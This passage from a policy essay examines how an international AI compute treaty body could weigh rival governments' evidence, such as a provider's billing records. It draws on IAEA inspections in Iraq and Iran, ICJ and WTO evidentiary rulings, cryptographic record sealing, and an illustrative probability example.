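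Iran called the documents forgeries. It argued that anyone could have altered electronic files and that the papers lacked the expected secrecy markings, but it accepted that some of the people and organizations named in them were real. Iran also complained that it could not examine the evidence properly. Some of the governments that had supplied documents would not let the agency give Iran copies, and the agency said in 2009 that this was making its discussions with Iran more difficult.

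The claim of forgery had a precedent. Before the Iraq war, the United States gave the IAEA letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency made fairly simple checks against other official correspondence and found mistakes in the letterheads, signatures and names of officials. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. The United States still invaded less than two weeks later.

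In its report of November 8, 2011, the IAEA explained why it found its information about Iran credible overall. It had more than a thousand pages from the original source, information from more than ten member states, and some evidence of its own. The agency checked whether these sources agreed on technical details, the people and organizations involved, and dates. It also interviewed members of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran and compared the documents with what Iran had said. It judged that the original set of documents was too large and complex to be a likely forgery. The agency concluded that Iran had carried out work relevant to a nuclear bomb, mostly in an organized program before the end of 2003.

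Agreement between sources is a good test of a claim only if the sources are independent. Ten governments could give the agency matching accounts because all ten were right, or because several had received the same ally's report. Similarly, the United States and Singapore might both report that a Chinese customer had rented cloud computing, but if both had learned of it from the same provider, the second report would add little.

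Russia's foreign ministry criticized the 2011 report as a politicized collection of mostly known facts. Yet ten days after the report appeared, Russia and China both voted for a Board resolution, passed 32 to 2, that expressed deep concern about Iran's program. They evidently thought the evidence justified further questions, despite Russia's objection to how the agency had presented it.

The argument then spread to the IAEA's methods in general. The agency was starting to plan inspections around everything it knew about a country, not just the nuclear material the country had declared. Russia led the opposition between 2012 and 2014, objecting that intelligence from a few Western governments was increasingly driving safeguards, the agency's system of inspections. Russia wanted the agency to base its conclusions on what inspectors had verified. The agency published a long explanation in 2014,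 and the Board took note of it without fully settling the dispute.

In December 2015 the IAEA issued its final assessment of the old allegations. It kept its main conclusion about an organized effort before 2004, but found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and saw no credible signs of it after 2009. The Board then closed the matter as part of the wider nuclear deal with Iran. The agency had waited years to visit Parchin, a suspected explosives site, and by the time inspectors arrived, Iran had altered it so much that they could learn relatively little.

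### Israel's archive and the votes of 2025

In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and stole a large archive of nuclear documents. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly named a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, as a secret store of nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency went there in February 2019 and took samples, which contained particles of processed uranium. Iran never gave an explanation that the agency considered credible.

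This was much better evidence than the laptop documents because the inspectors had collected the particles themselves, even though an adversary had supplied the address. Russia and China were still less willing to act on it than they had been in 2011, and both voted against Board resolutions urging Iran to cooperate in 2020 and 2022.

On May 31, 2025, the IAEA reported that Turquzabad and two other places had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, but that it had no credible indications of such a program continuing. Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organization replied that the report relied on forged Israeli documents. On June 12 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

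Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The Board had not authorized the attacks, and Israel may well have attacked regardless of the vote. But Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for them, and its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with inspectors. A government deciding whether to let foreigners verify its data centers would probably remember that the bombing followed the Board's vote.

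By autumn the objections had moved from the evidence to the agency's authority to report on it. European governments had triggered the return of UN sanctions in September. Iran, Russia and China considered this invalid, and in October they jointly told the Security Council that the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired. Their representatives in Vienna told the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, that his mandate to report under that resolution had also ended. The Board disagreed, and in November 2025 it asked Iran for a prompt account of its enriched uranium and bombed sites, again by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 12 countries abstaining.

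### Who accepted the evidence

| Case | Who supplied the evidence | Could the accused examine it? | What inspectors checked themselves | Did the major powers accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1995 | Suppliers, and reportedly Israel | Partly; UNSCOM held some back | Drums, documents, sites and staff | Largely; the Security Council kept sanctions |
| North Korea, 1993 | The United States | It could dispute the images and knew the sites | Plutonium and waste samples, but not the two sites | China voted against referral, then abstained |
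| Iran, 2011 | The United States and other states | Partly; some states withheld copies | Interviews, procurement data and consistency | Russia and China backed a resolution expressing concern |
| Iran, 2019–2025 | Israel, for Turquzabad | It could inspect the site and dispute the findings | Uranium particles from the site | Russia and China voted against |

China's votes seem to have depended more on its relations with the accused and the accusers than on the quality of the evidence. On quality alone, the Turquzabad evidence should have been easier for China to accept than the laptop documents. But by 2020 the United States had abandoned the nuclear deal that China had helped to negotiate, and relations between the two countries were much worse than in 2011. Better evidence can still persuade less committed countries and help inspectors avoid mistakes. It probably wouldn't persuade a major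 power that had already decided to protect an ally, and it would be even less likely to persuade one that was itself accused.

Iraq is the only case in which an adversary's records helped to produce a confession, and its circumstances were very unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council could keep it under a trade embargo until inspectors were satisfied. The inspectors could go almost anywhere without notice. UNMOVIC doubts that such powers will be a model for later inspections, and Tucker says that an inspection regime imposed on a defeated country is far more intrusive than anything states could negotiate. Tucker also credits UNSCOM's detective work with persuading the Security Council to keep the embargo when France and Russia wanted to lift it.

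China has a veto in the UN Security Council, so it could block any resolution to punish it for exceeding a compute limit. It also wouldn't need anyone's permission to resume trade. A treaty body that found a large amount of unexplained computing could ask China about it, but the only pressure to answer would be the risk of losing benefits China wanted to keep, such as access to chips or to reports on American companies.

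## How an international body could weigh compelled company data

A body verifying an AI treaty would get many of its leads from governments that distrust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, relies mainly on its members to give the technical body key intelligence, and the staff would have to decide how far to believe it. Judges have to publish their reasons for believing a document, which weapons inspectors have often kept private. Negotiators could therefore borrow a good deal from international courts, even if no dispute over compute ever reached one.

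### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, in a channel that the British navy had swept in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. Britain argued that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, or had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice (1949), the UN court for disputes between governments, rejected the conspiracy claim but accepted that Albania had known about the mines.

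Britain's main witness to the conspiracy was a naval officer named Kovacic, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships in the port of Sibenik. The court sent two experts to Sibenik to check. It decided that even if he had seen the loading, this did not prove where the ships had laid the mines, and that a charge so grave required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It treated what Kovacic had heard from other people as mere allegation.

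Britain also had to show that Albania knew about the mines, but it could hardly collect direct proof of what Albanian officials had seen, because Albania controlled the coast. The judges held that this control did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, but that it did allow Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

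Britain met that standard. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its guns had fired toward British cruisers in May. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookout posts. After Britain found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not the mines. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

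A compute body could reason in the same way about data centers inside China. If Beijing kept inspectors out, the body could draw inferences from chip imports, electricity use and satellite images. But the case for relying on inference is much weaker for the thousand chips in Malaysia, because Washington can get direct evidence from the American provider and has little excuse for not presenting it.

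The court also ruled that a government can't answer a request for an explanation just by saying it knows nothing. It may have to describe what it did to find out. Under a similar rule, China would have to say whether it questioned the company in Hangzhou and what the company answered.

Britain had obtained its best evidence illegally. Three weeks after the explosions, its minesweepers entered Albanian waters without permission and cut 22 mines while a French naval officer observed. The court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty and that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to "the most powerful States", but it still relied on the mines as evidence. A treaty body could likewise agree with China that Washington had no right to demand a provider's file and still use the file. China would presumably ask for a stricter rule, like the test-ban treaty's condition that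 national data must come from lawful sources.

### Who gains from a statement

In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining its harbors. The United States refused to take part in the main hearings. The court received sworn statements from Nicaraguan ministers and the American secretary of state that contradicted each other on some facts.

In its 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment, the International Court of Justice gave extra credit to testimony from witnesses who had nothing to gain or lose from the result, and to any part of a government's evidence that went against its own interest. It treated the rest of what ministers said "with great reserve". It refused to count a witness's opinion about what had probably happened as proof. It also warned that many press reports of the same fact may come from one source, in which case they have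 "no greater value as evidence than the original source".

Under the rule about interest, if Washington released a provider's ledger showing that a Chinese company had stayed within its declared limit, the ledger would deserve more belief than one that accused the company, because Washington would normally prefer the accusation. The same goes for a Chinese record that incriminated a Chinese customer. But a White House that wanted to protect a trade deal, or the treaty itself, might be glad to clear China, so the body would have to consider what Washington wanted at the time.

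The court applied these ideas in more detail in its 2005 judgment on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim that Uganda had invaded it. In the text reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, the court said it would "treat with caution evidentiary materials specially prepared for this case" and material from a single source, and would prefer "contemporaneous evidence from persons with direct knowledge".

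Congo claimed that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on its Kitona base on August 4, 1998. It offered an interview with an airline pilot who had seen Ugandans at a hotel. But a lawyer from a Congolese military security service had conducted the interview more than three years after the attack, when the lawsuit was already under way. The court did not consider that setting likely to produce impartial evidence. It was also wary of a sworn denial by the Ugandan army's chief of staff, which he had prepared for the case. Congo's claim was weakened most by its own documents from 1998, in which it had blamed the attack on Rwanda and hadn't mentioned Uganda. The court found the claim about Kitona unproven.

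Congo did much better with the capture of the town of Beni. The commander of the Ugandan forces had told a Ugandan judicial inquiry, under oath, that his troops took it on August 7. That was an admission by a senior officer, and the court accepted the date.

Kateka, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, objected that the court had thrown out a large amount of material for lack of corroboration, including reports from a UN-affiliated news network. Uganda had appointed Kateka, but the objection is fair. A compute body that demanded corroboration for everything might never establish anything about a government that was good at hiding things.

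### When a government withholds the evidence

Trade judges have gone further than the International Court of Justice in deciding what to do when a state refuses to hand over evidence. In the late 1990s Brazil accused Canada of subsidizing exports of regional aircraft through a state lender. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel asked Canada for the terms on which the lender had financed planes for ASA, an American airline. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made out a case and that the panel's safeguards for business secrets were inadequate.

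In 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both excuses. Members have a duty to answer a panel's requests, and they can't decide for themselves whether the other side has made its case. The excuse about business secrets was especially weak because Canada had proposed the safeguards and the panel had adopted them with one change.

The Appellate Body also confirmed that a panel may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing information would have hurt the government that withheld it. The judges stressed that this is a matter of logic and not a punishment, and that panels should warn a government before doing it. They thought they might well have drawn the inference themselves, but they found no legal error in the panel's decision not to, so Brazil lost the point and the subsidy remained unproven.

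The International Court of Justice was more lenient toward Britain in the Corfu case. When the court asked for certain naval orders, Britain refused, citing secrecy. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal because the ships' behavior fitted Britain's account. In both cases, the weight given to a refusal depended on the other facts.

An adverse inference also depends on how unusual the refusal is. If China refused every request for company data on principle, whether or not it was innocent, the body could infer almost nothing from its refusal in the Malaysian case. A refusal would become informative only once governments routinely answered such requests. The rule would also have to apply to accusers. If Washington handed over one customer's invoices but refused to show the rest of the ledger, the body should suspect that the rest would weaken the accusation.

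WTO rules on some subsidies contain another provision worth copying. If a government unreasonably refuses to provide information, the panel ordinarily shouldn't ask later for information that would help that government. A similar rule would discourage a state from withholding its logs at first and then producing favorable ones later.

### What compulsion does to a record

Some of Brazil's evidence about the aircraft deal came from a quarterly report that American law required ASA's parent company to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Appellate Body treated the report as ordinary evidence. Compulsion alone does not make a record false, and the risk of a penalty for lying may make it more accurate. However, the United States was neither the accuser nor the accused in that dispute. In a dispute over Chinese computing, the government that compelled the record would also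 be the accuser.

The courts' tests would give fairly clear results for an American file. The courts would give weight to the billing lines, which would also fare well under American rules on business records. A compliance officer's view that the customer "appears to be controlled from China" is an opinion, and would count only alongside other evidence. A statement that federal agents took from a frightened employee two years later would look rather like the Congolese pilot's interview. Washington's summary of the file would be material prepared for the case.

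Even the billing lines could mislead if officials altered them, selected only some of them or left out their context. Suppose the file on the thousand chips contains a genuine invoice for 2.16 million chip-hours. A cooling failure then shut down half the chips for thirty days, and the provider issued a credit note for 360,000 chip-hours. Without the credit note, the file's total is 20 percent too high, even though every document in it is authentic. China might also have declared the rental under the parent company's name, in which case the Singapore subsidiary would only seem to be missing from the declaration.

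Selection can also make honest customers look suspicious. If American officials search the files of 200 honest Chinese customers, and 5 percent of those files contain something that looks incriminating, the officials will have ten apparent suspects to show the body.

### Sealing the books in advance

Alteration is the easiest of these problems to solve. Arms control researchers have worked out how a government can commit to a set of facts without revealing them. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for use with North Korea, which would not want to give the United States a list of its nuclear sites early in a negotiation. North Korea would write a complete declaration but publish only the declaration's cryptographic fingerprint. It could then reveal one site at a time, and inspectors could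 confirm that each had been in the original.

The scheme arranges the fingerprints in a tree. The computer fingerprints each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains at the top. Anyone who holds the top fingerprint can check a single entry using a few other fingerprints along its branch, without learning what the other entries contain. Philippe and colleagues gave each of the 151,200 points on a map grid its own place in the tree, whether or not it held a site. If the United States spotted something by satellite at an unlisted point, North Korea would have to open that entry, and an empty one would lead to a special inspection.

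*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, by Perry and Daniil Zhukov (2025), extends the idea to records that change every day. Each time a warhead moved or went in for maintenance, its owner would add a line to the warhead's file and send the other side a fingerprint. Each line would also include the fingerprint of the line before it, so nobody could rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. At regular intervals, the other side could pick a line and demand to see parts of it. The system combines an American and a Russian fingerprinting method and stays secure as long as either one does. Perry and Zhukov's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

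For AI, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies fingerprints to the data flowing in and out of a data center, but not to contracts or invoices. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to seal cloud companies' customer records for a treaty, though it would be a fairly small step and might work as follows.

At the end of each month, the American provider would build a tree of fingerprints from every line of its ledger, including rentals, refunds and cancellations. It would send the top fingerprint to the treaty body, Washington and Beijing at the same time. The provider would need to mix a secret random number into each line before fingerprinting it. Otherwise Beijing could guess a line, such as "Subsidiary S, 1,000 chips, March", fingerprint the guess and check whether it matched one in the tree. The provider could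 combine an American fingerprinting method with a Chinese one.

With the common 256-bit fingerprints, the monthly deposit would be 32 bytes. To prove that a given line was among a million in the March ledger, the provider would need about 20 other fingerprints, or 640 bytes. In Perry and Zhukov's system, a computer takes about half an hour to prove that each update obeys the treaty without revealing the update. A simple check that nobody had changed an invoice would not need that proof.

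If Washington accused the Hangzhou company in October, the body could ask for the March line and compare it with the March fingerprint. If the two matched, Washington could not have tailored the line to an accusation made seven months later. A provider that began sealing its records in January 2027 could show only that nobody had changed its 2026 records since that January. American providers could start sealing their records before any treaty exists, because the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the records.

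According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Amazon's CloudTrail service already uses fingerprints to protect customers' activity logs from tampering, but customers have to trust Amazon to run it. That doesn't work when Amazon is a party to the dispute, so a treaty would need the fingerprints to be deposited outside the provider's control.

A seal preserves false entries as well as true ones. If a clerk recorded a shell company as the customer in March, the October check would confirm only that the clerk had done so. A provider working with its government could also invent a rental from the start. One defense would be to send each customer its own entries every month and give it thirty days to object. The Singapore subsidiary would then notice an invented rental in April, long before anyone used it as evidence. But this wouldn't help if the provider had also invented the customer, or if the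 real customer was willing to accept a false entry.

Sealing doesn't prevent selection either, unless the body chooses which lines to open. It also doesn't force anyone to keep the original ledger, so the treaty would have to require that too, and treat any sealed record the provider could no longer produce as a reason for suspicion. Perry and Zhukov expect warhead inspections to remain necessary, and inspections would still be necessary here too.

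### From a file to a conclusion

Suppose Washington tells the treaty body that the Hangzhou company used a thousand chips that China failed to declare. The staff should first establish who made each document in the file, when and why, and who has handled it since. They would then get their own copy from the provider, as UN inspectors in Iraq did with suppliers, and use it instead of Washington's.

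Next the staff would test whether the records are authentic by comparing them with the March fingerprint, bank receipts and the site's electricity bill. Even an authentic invoice needs context, so they would ask for the building's full ledger, with other customers' names masked. If the building holds 5,000 chips and the ledger accounts for 3,800, somebody has to explain the other 1,200. The staff would also ask how many customers' files American officials had searched before they found this one.

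China would then get the same documents and enough time to question its company. It might produce the credit note, show that the rental was in its declaration under another name, or prove that the subsidiary had resold the chips to a Brazilian bank. The staff should hear China's response before they form a firm view, both out of fairness and because the accused government often knows things that nobody else does.

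The staff would also look for a source independent of the provider. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, including energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They expect each method to fail sometimes and suggest combining several so that each covers for the others' weaknesses. In the Malaysian case, Chinese customs data would be useless because the chips never entered China. A record of a bank transfer from Hangzhou would be much better, provided the staff got it from the bank and not from the provider's file.

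### A worked example with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much the source's honesty matters. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 cases like this one, a Chinese company really did use undeclared chips, and that in the other 900 the accusation is false. An incriminating provider record turns up in 80 percent of the true cases (80 records) and, through honest mistakes, in 5 percent of the false ones (45 records). If the body receives such a record, the chance that the accusation is true is 80 out of 125, or 64 percent.

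Suppose Washington selects or shapes records to support its accusations, so that an incriminating record turns up in 30 percent of the false cases. There are still 80 such records in true cases, but now there are 270 in false ones. The chance that an accusation backed by such a record is true falls to 80 out of 350, or 23 percent. The record might look exactly the same whether or not Washington had selected or shaped it.

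The general formula is

P = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability before the record arrives, *a* is the share of true cases that produce such a record, and *b* is the share of false cases that do.

An independent source can restore much of the lost confidence. Suppose the body obtains a bank transfer that is eight times as likely to exist if there was a violation. The odds of a violation were 80 to 270. They become 640 to 270, a probability of about 70 percent. If the provider's record had been honest, the same transfer would have raised the probability from 64 to 93 percent.

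But the bank transfer raises the chance from 23 to 70 percent only if it is independent evidence. A second government's report that came from the same provider should leave the chance at 23 percent, and a body that treated it like the bank transfer would raise its estimate to 70 percent without any new evidence.

The same arithmetic supports the rule about statements against interest. Suppose Washington hands over a record that clears the Chinese company, and that it would do so in 40 percent of cases where the allegation is false but only 2 percent of cases where it is true. The chance of a violation falls from 10 percent to about half a percent. If Beijing produced the record instead, and would do so in 95 percent of false cases and 90 percent of true ones, the chance would fall only to 9.5 percent.

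Nobody knows the real figures, and the starting probability would be especially controversial. Washington might put the chance of a violation at 30 percent and Beijing at 1 percent. The honest record would raise those estimates to 87 and 14 percent. The body could avoid part of this dispute by reporting only how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over the other, which doesn't depend on the starting probability. The honest record is 16 times as likely if there was a violation as if there wasn't, while the shaped one is less than 3 times as likely. To estimate the error rate, the body could have inspectors check a random sample of provider records that no government had complained about. This would reveal ordinary mistakes, but not how often Washington shaped its accusations.

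### How sure the body should be before it acts

The body should require more evidence for each more serious step. A private question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a mistaken public finding that China broke a treaty could do a great deal.

| Step | Evidence needed | Chance of a violation in the example | What the accused state would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | A record of known origin | 23 percent | An answer based on its own inquiries |
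| Formal clarification | A sealed record, the full ledger and an unexplained conflict with the state's declaration | 64 percent | Documents by a deadline |
| Inspection | The record and an independent source | 70 to 93 percent | Access to the site and the customer |
| Finding | Evidence that inspectors collected themselves, with no reasonable innocent explanation left | Well above 93 percent | Whatever remedy the treaty sets |

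These percentages are illustrations, not proposed treaty thresholds. The right threshold depends on how the harm of a mistaken step compares with the harm of missing a violation. If a wrong finding does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the body should be at least 90 percent sure before it makes a finding. A 23 percent probability of a violation would justify an inspection if a wasted visit did less than about 30 percent as much harm as a missed violation. Governments would probably insist on a higher probability, because they regard inspections as opportunities for spying.

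Even 93 percent confidence is low for a finding. If the body condemned a government every time it was 93 percent sure, about one in fifteen of its findings would be false. The Corfu standard of no reasonable doubt is stricter, and an American file could hardly meet it alone. In practice, the file would serve mainly to start the process, which is also the most China seems likely to accept.

A refusal to cooperate should move a case up the table only after a warning, and usually only by one step. If China wouldn't answer a private question, the body could demand a formal clarification. If China then refused an inspection, the body could report the refusal and, if the other facts were strong enough, draw an adverse inference about the violation. If the United States refused to supply the full ledger, the body should go no further than asking a question.

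### Confidentiality and the people who would judge

Neither rival would hand over full ledgers without knowing who would read them. Canada lost its argument about business secrets largely because safeguards it had proposed were already in place. A compute treaty would need agreed safeguards from the start, or any government could use their absence as an excuse to withhold records. The body might mask customers' names until a case reached formal clarification, and let staff read the most sensitive files only on the provider's premises.

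Investigations become more sensitive once they go beyond billing records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the information needed to rerun a data center's work could in some futures be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Providing an answer that proved its innocence might therefore harm China more than the accusation, unless the body could confirm the answer and tell Washington only the result.

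The body can't keep evidence secret from the accused country, though. Iran complained, with some justification, that it had to answer documents it couldn't examine. A reasonable rule would let the body ask questions based on evidence China hadn't seen, but not base a finding on it. The United States would then have to disclose evidence to China if it wanted a finding based on it, even when doing so could expose a source.

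The choice of staff could be just as contentious. Wasil and colleagues leave to later research how an AI treaty body should make decisions and divide power among its members. UNSCOM's experience suggests that the body should employ its analysts directly rather than borrow them from governments. Beijing would probably also object to an American working alone on a Chinese company's file, and Washington to the reverse, so the body might assign such files to pairs of analysts from other countries.

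International tribunals have taken two approaches to the nationality of the people who decide a case. WTO panels normally exclude citizens of the countries in the dispute. The International Court of Justice allows a government with no judge of its nationality on the bench to choose a judge for the case, as Uganda did with Kateka. That judge can see all the evidence, argue with the other judges and publish a dissent, but can't block the decision. The court's approach might suit the United States and China better, since each would have a judge who could check that nobody had hidden or ignored its evidence.

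Governments can also disable a tribunal by refusing to staff it. New members of the WTO's Appellate Body need every government's approval. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear new appeals. A compute treaty could guard against this by keeping members in office until their successors arrive.
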